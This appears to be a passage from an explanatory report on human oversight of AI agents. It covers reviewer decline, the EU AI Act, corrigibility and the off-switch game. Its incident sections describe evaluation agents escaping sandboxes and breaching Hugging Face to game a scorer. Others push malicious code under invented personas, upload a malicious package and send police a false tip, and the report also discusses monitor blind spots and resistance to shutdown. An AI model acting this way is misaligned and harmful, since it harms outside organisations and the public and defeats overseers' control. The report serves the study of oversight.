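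He and colleagues measured no obvious damage from this. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the missing reviews would have found little, and a silent approval may come from a reviewer who read the code carefully and had nothing to add. But the researchers stress that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

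The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may have changed less. Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects for AI research and found that another person had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among the heavily automated contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

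Software companies disagree about whether to resist this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck on productivity and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is in the first camp and tells its agents that humans must not review code.

### Protecting the overseer's attention and skill

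Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she gets worse at judging it.

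Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor scrutiny could make later systems harder to scrutinise. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. Tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training may favour agents that present their work that way. This is plausible, but they have not measured it. Some of their evidence for declining skill comes from people using AI for their own tasks, including a study of essay writers' brain activity, and may not apply to trained staff whose main job is supervision.

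They propose six kinds of remedy. Designers can add friction, for instance by having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's. They can save her attention for decisions that need judgement and let her review related actions together. Employers can monitor how well oversight is working, give people regular practice at the task without AI, and schedule breaks and rotations. They can also separate roles, so that the person approving the work doesn't benefit from its approval.

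Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven. Buçinca's experiment supports adding friction, while Skitka's suggests that training people about their own biases will only partly work. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent during Anthropic's sessions is a good argument for making them shorter, although it doesn't show that a break would restore a reviewer's attention.

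A company can monitor oversight by planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were drills should reduce that problem. If a company planted 20 dangerous requests in a month and its staff approved 17, it would know that it couldn't rely on them to catch such requests.

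One could object that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Experienced users of Claude Code had clearly adapted, which gives the objection some support, but it is unknown whether they had become better at catching harmful actions.

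Samir Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, so its similar conclusions aren't fully independent. Passi and Singh's report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The report also cites the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the final result might never learn about the attempted edit.

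Passi and Singh set conditions for effective intervention that are close to those of Sterz and colleagues. A person who can't meet these conditions becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure she could not prevent. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it, and to set limits before the agent starts. They want the organisations that use agents to give overseers enough time, training and authority, and to secure access to the records after an incident. The fieldwork is good evidence of how failures escape notice, but it doesn't show how many more failures people would catch if employers followed this advice.

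### Ordinary oversight in a safety case

AI companies have also relied on human oversight when arguing that their models are safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. One premise was that people can't cause severe harm under the ordinary checks an employer applies to its staff. DeepMind inferred that an AI under comparable checks would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It argued from its tests that Gemini either lacked this ability or wasn't aware enough of its own situation.

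*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the premise. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit, but found no threat modelling, case studies or data behind the premise, which they called "an intuitive analogy". They also gave two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

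The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers put the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. DeepMind could also answer that both were accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate sabotage, which colleagues might recognise as suspicious. But if ordinary checks miss an innocent mistake, they could also miss a deliberate fault that looks like a mistake. The premise also depends on how closely people check one another's work, which can change. At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests no longer had any human review.

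### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

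Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, so a coding agent doesn't come under Article 14 just because it acts on its own.

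The experiments on automation bias give mixed support to these rules. Awareness of the bias reduced only one kind of error in Skitka's study, and adding a second person didn't help. Her pairs worked together, though, so the Act's requirement that two people check a match separately may work better.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that such policies can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. For example, an agency that cannot defend a risk-scoring program on its merits can say that an official always makes the final decision, and the official takes the blame if the program goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned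 oversight works. The public would review that justification and evidence before the agency adopted the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that overseers can easily fail, that they can introduce errors of their own, and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They propose designing oversight better. They define it as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign, train people for and support, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

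They also divide the work into layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient while a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over thousands of scans. A compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports. Oversight then depends less on the person whose attention is most likely to fail. An analyst comparing many cases could also find faults that no single case reveals, such as the hiring program's bias against people with career breaks.

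The layers help less with a single irreversible action, because an analyst who studies trends will see it only afterwards. An organisation that sets up oversight as Gaube and colleagues suggest still has to find out whether its own overseers reduce harm. For common errors, it can compare results with and without overseers, and for rare ones it can plant errors, as Anthropic did. Green would require that evidence before anyone used the system. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

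## What happened in 2026 when AI agents exceeded their instructions?

In 2026, AI agents run by several organisations did things nobody had asked for, some of them to outside companies and members of the public. These incidents tested the organisations' overseers without anyone planning it, unlike tests in which errors are planted deliberately.

Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give an agent hacking puzzles to find out how dangerous the model could be. Typically the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a "flag", a secret string of characters that proves it got in. The testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. They then rely on limiting the agent's access, monitoring its actions, and trusting its tendency to stay within the task.

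### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of hacking puzzles called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI expected each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. The agents had access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used it to get out of the sandbox.

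The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the service as a message board. By 26 May some of these agents had reached the internet.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in:

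- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it and rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

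The leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. Others in the company had seen it, but the information did not reach those with the authority to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. From 11 to 13 July agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the systems that run its service.

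Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents’ behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent coordinated others, giving them hundreds of assignments.

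Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible at that point. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, this time because agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation.

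OpenAI's staff therefore played no part in ending the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity had already dropped by 12 July, before Hugging Face shut them out. This was partly because many of the runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the researchers identified, and partly because the agents were not finding what they were looking for.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It later paused some of its training.

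### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. By the time of the attack, the agents already had a way to produce the flags without solving the puzzles. They had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how to get past this check.

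OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports much of this second account. It says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. The scorer OpenAI actually used did not check how agents got the flag, so the whole attack did not improve their scores.

The agents were trying to get a high score on tasks that were often impossible, and neither account suggests that they meant to hurt Hugging Face. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the puzzles discussed on the board. In their prompts, agents were told to use one particular weakness in the target program and that any other method would fail, so an agent with an impossible puzzle could not succeed while following its instructions.

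Training had also rewarded the research model for breaking rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the model. As in Marks's thumbs-up example, the reward was the same for doing the task as for appearing to do it, and nobody noticed the difference during training.

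The inquiry shows how hard it is to oversee agents on this scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spot-checked its findings, caught a number of errors and said they could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

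### The AI Security Institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had a problem that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not expect the agents to use the internet against real people.

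Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Someone else who came across the agent's code suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

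These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Oversight after the alert was much better than what OpenAI's staff had managed in June. But the alert came from general network monitoring, up to three days after the activity began, and the evaluation itself had no monitoring. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

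### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

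A different model was responsible in each case, and they behaved differently when they met evidence that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web domain. In four runs it broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Each time it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
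- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
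- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these cases dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The review also missed one incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January. The transcripts were in a separate batch that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR.

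In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had relied on false information that people gave them. That explanation fits how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real by the end. A later experiment weakens it further. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer, and the model recognised that possibility but continued its attack.

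### A police tip, visa forms and Medicare

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, some involving government websites. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes one from 18 July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used a public website to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nobody had thought to forbid filling in forms.

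Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, according to the White House, and told the police in the week of its report. The police called the delay unacceptable. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website. All were incomplete, and officials did not consider them. OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Census Bureau.

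Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems right for the visa forms. A false tip in a murder inquiry could do more damage, because detectives might follow it up or suspect an innocent person.

In another case, an AI agent gained access on 18 June to a web portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

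### How long it took to notice

The delay before anyone noticed ranged from days to months:

| Incident | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Up to 2 days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | About 10 weeks |
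| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Came to light in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | Anthropic, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | 6 to 8 months |

The delays were shortest where someone was monitoring a network for intruders or strange traffic. The long delays at Anthropic ended when people reviewed old transcripts of what the agents had done. The company had the evidence all along but had not examined it closely enough.

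Agents can take many actions during even a short delay. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face over a weekend, which works out to several hundred an hour.

The table includes only incidents that have been discovered. If some breaches from early 2026 are still undiscovered, they have already gone unnoticed for longer than most of those listed, so the true average delay is probably higher.

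### Containment, monitoring and restraint

Different safeguards failed in different incidents. OpenAI tried to contain its agents, but they got out. Anthropic wrongly believed its agents were contained. AISI chose to give its agents open internet access, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox that protected its other systems. Better barriers would have helped in all three cases, but AISI would first have had to decide to restrict internet access.

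OpenAI had AI monitors that could read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The people who received the 27 June alert correctly identified the source but let the run continue.

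The agents did not reliably restrain themselves. Of the 533 agents on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, according to Wijk and colleagues, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

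When a single agent stops, as Anthropic's research model did, its attack ends, but refusals of this kind help less when many agents work together. If the proportions had been reversed and 90 per cent had refused, about 50 agents would still have been attacking Hugging Face, with access to everything the others had posted.

### Faulty tests or narrow escapes?

One can read these incidents as accidents in badly set-up tests. The testers had removed safeguards on purpose, several tasks were impossible or wrongly described, and the worst harm was the theft of credentials and data from a few companies. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and later drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar). OpenAI found that its research models' tendency to attack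 infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

This reading is persuasive about the causes and offers some reassurance to users of the released products, but it assumes that testers will set up future tests correctly. The organisations involved were among the world's most experienced at testing AI, and each was wrong about what its agents could reach or would do.

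The other reading is based on who stopped the agents. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about the attack. A maintainer who had not been warned, and may have been unpaid, rejected the malicious code from AISI's test, and PyPI's automatic checks removed Claude's package. Anthropic started its review because of another company's public disclosure, and it found the January case while preparing files for someone else. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

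OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation that identified its agents, and AISI discovered its incident without outside help. Still, the small amount of harm is poor evidence that oversight worked, because it owed much to the fact that the agents happened to be pursuing mostly a better score. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim would also have had two days inside Hugging Face.

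### Why there is no failure rate

These cases do not show how often AI agents in general exceed their instructions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second.

AISI's figure comes from one hard challenge with open internet access. The ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic's total is narrower because it includes only runs that broke into an outside organisation. Its first search also missed a batch of transcripts.

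Ordinary use is even harder to measure, because nobody has published how many actions AI agents take in total or what share of them anyone reviews. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The rate would be about one in 23,000 if those incidents came from a million comparable, thoroughly checked runs, or one in 23 million if they came from a billion. If most runs went unchecked, the true number of incidents could be far higher than 44.

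In July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more plausible, but companies were searching harder by then, which would uncover more incidents even if agents behaved no worse. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. To show how often incidents occur, companies would also have to publish how many runs they searched and how many incidents of a known kind their search would have missed.

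## Is it enough that people can stop or retrain the system?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that day it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The shutdown worked, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching off a model on known machines is often a practical and effective safeguard. But they argue it works only if people detect the danger in time, can reach the parts causing it, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard.

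### What a stop button can't do

As Wiener warned, people may not know when to use the switch until it is too late. In August, OpenAI set a time limit for this decision. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that alert three teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause depends on people in OpenAI's account, though Fortune (2026) called it automatic.

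The new monitoring was soon tested when, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was far quicker than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to learn of the attack on Hugging Face. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams took about five times as long as it allowed.

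Stopping one copy of a system may leave others running. A company can shut down every copy on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't stop the copies other people have downloaded. Agents can also leave software behind. Ending Anthropic's test, for example, would not have removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the outside computers that had already run it.

Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it couldn't make its private source code secret again by switching off the agents that had downloaded it.

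Even when people know they should stop a system, they may be unwilling to accept the disruption. Suppose a hospital has let an AI system schedule its surgeries for years, and nobody on the staff remembers how to schedule them by hand. The managers have the authority to switch it off, but they would have to cancel surgeries. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over.

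### The off-switch game

A stop button may also fail because the system resists. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found that each of the seven models they tested failed to obey requests to stop in at least one scenario.

A machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

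In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure whether an action it is considering would help or harm her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is

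0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

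Real overseers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 when e exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that error rate, a robot that cares only about the person's interests will bypass her.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes she can make before it stops deferring to her. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will bypass her if she errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes people would want a system to bypass the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a system that is wrongly confident would bypass a competent adult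 too.

The kind of mistakes she makes also matters. An overseer who approves everything blocks no good actions, so waiting for her is worth 7, the same as acting immediately. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch protects nobody because she never uses it. Anthropic's testers behaved much like this overseer, refusing only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

The result depends on the robot already trying to serve the person's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI this aim is a difficult open problem. The robot also needs the right amount of doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much doubt defers too often to be of much use.

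### Designing an agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), published a year before the off-switch game, describes how a correctable, or corrigible, agent should behave. It should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

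They first considered a simple design, in which the agent scores points for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and points for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing how many points shutdown should earn. Suppose the task earns 100 points and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can spend effort on influencing the programmers, which reduces its score for the task to 95. It can use this influence to make sure that nobody presses the button, or to raise the chance that someone does to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are then:

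| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 95 | 18.5 | Prevents it |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 | Leaves it alone |
| 200 | 120 | 95 | 189.5 | Provokes it |

The case in the last row may be the most dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't press the shutdown button itself might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

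In the middle row, the agent leaves the button alone because it is indifferent between the two outcomes. But an indifferent agent also gains nothing by repairing a broken button or ensuring that agents it builds obey one. None of the designs Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five of the requirements it takes from Soares and colleagues in every setting of a broad class. It proposes giving the agent several separate objectives instead, with deference to people ranked above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* changes the goal so that an agent that accepts an update receives the reward it predicted it would have earned by avoiding the update, and so has no reason to resist. Both proposals depend on developers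 being able to make a trained model pursue the goal they have designed, but with today's training methods they can't be sure which goal a model has learned.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so have no reason to prolong their own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple coin-collecting games. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent extends the game, while one equally likely to choose either length collects 50.5 coins on average. An owner might accept this loss, since she could extend the game herself when she wanted the extra coins.

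Thorstad also doubts that the theory shows it is hard to stop an AI in an emergency. He argues that the theorems leave out what an agent learns from being asked to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares at all about people's wishes should likewise treat an urgent order to stop as evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

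Thorstad's argument is a good objection to the claim that resistance follows from rationality alone, but it depends on the agent acting on what it knows about people's wishes, which trained models don't always do. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognised that it was outside their task. Nobody had told them to stop, though, so their behaviour doesn't directly test the argument.

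### What the 2026 pauses achieved

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It isolated its training environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but other research continued.

Anthropic did something similar. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own evaluations, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning.

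Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, the research model reached the chatbot. The August measures had not kept every agent offline, although they probably helped OpenAI notice the escape much sooner. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked.

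OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, though they had not verified the fixes.

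The pauses gave engineers time to find and repair faults, which they could hardly have done safely while the agents were running. The pauses were less useful against faults nobody had found yet, as the September escape showed.

### What retraining achieved

Developers can also respond to a failure by retraining. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. It counted how often a model tried to break into those targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained more heavily to respect restrictions, never did.

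AISI got the opposite result with a different test. It counted how often a model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. All the attacks were simulated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to break into forbidden targets | 56% | 0% |
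| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards. The results may differ because OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it had already studied, so its training may have prevented that kind of failure but not others. Astra is also better at hacking, and AISI counted completed attacks, so greater skill could explain part of the increase. But in some of AISI's runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, which is a failure of restraint.

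OpenAI's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because Astra is a new model, not a corrected copy of Sol. A fairer experiment would take two copies of one model, give only one the corrective training, and test both on failures the developers hadn't seen.

Improvements can also disappear in the next version. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later it shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the newer model was more deceptive in tests and sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks without asking. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 was better at persisting with difficult work, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI found the problem in testing and withheld the model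 from the public, but it had not yet shown that it could correct the behaviour.

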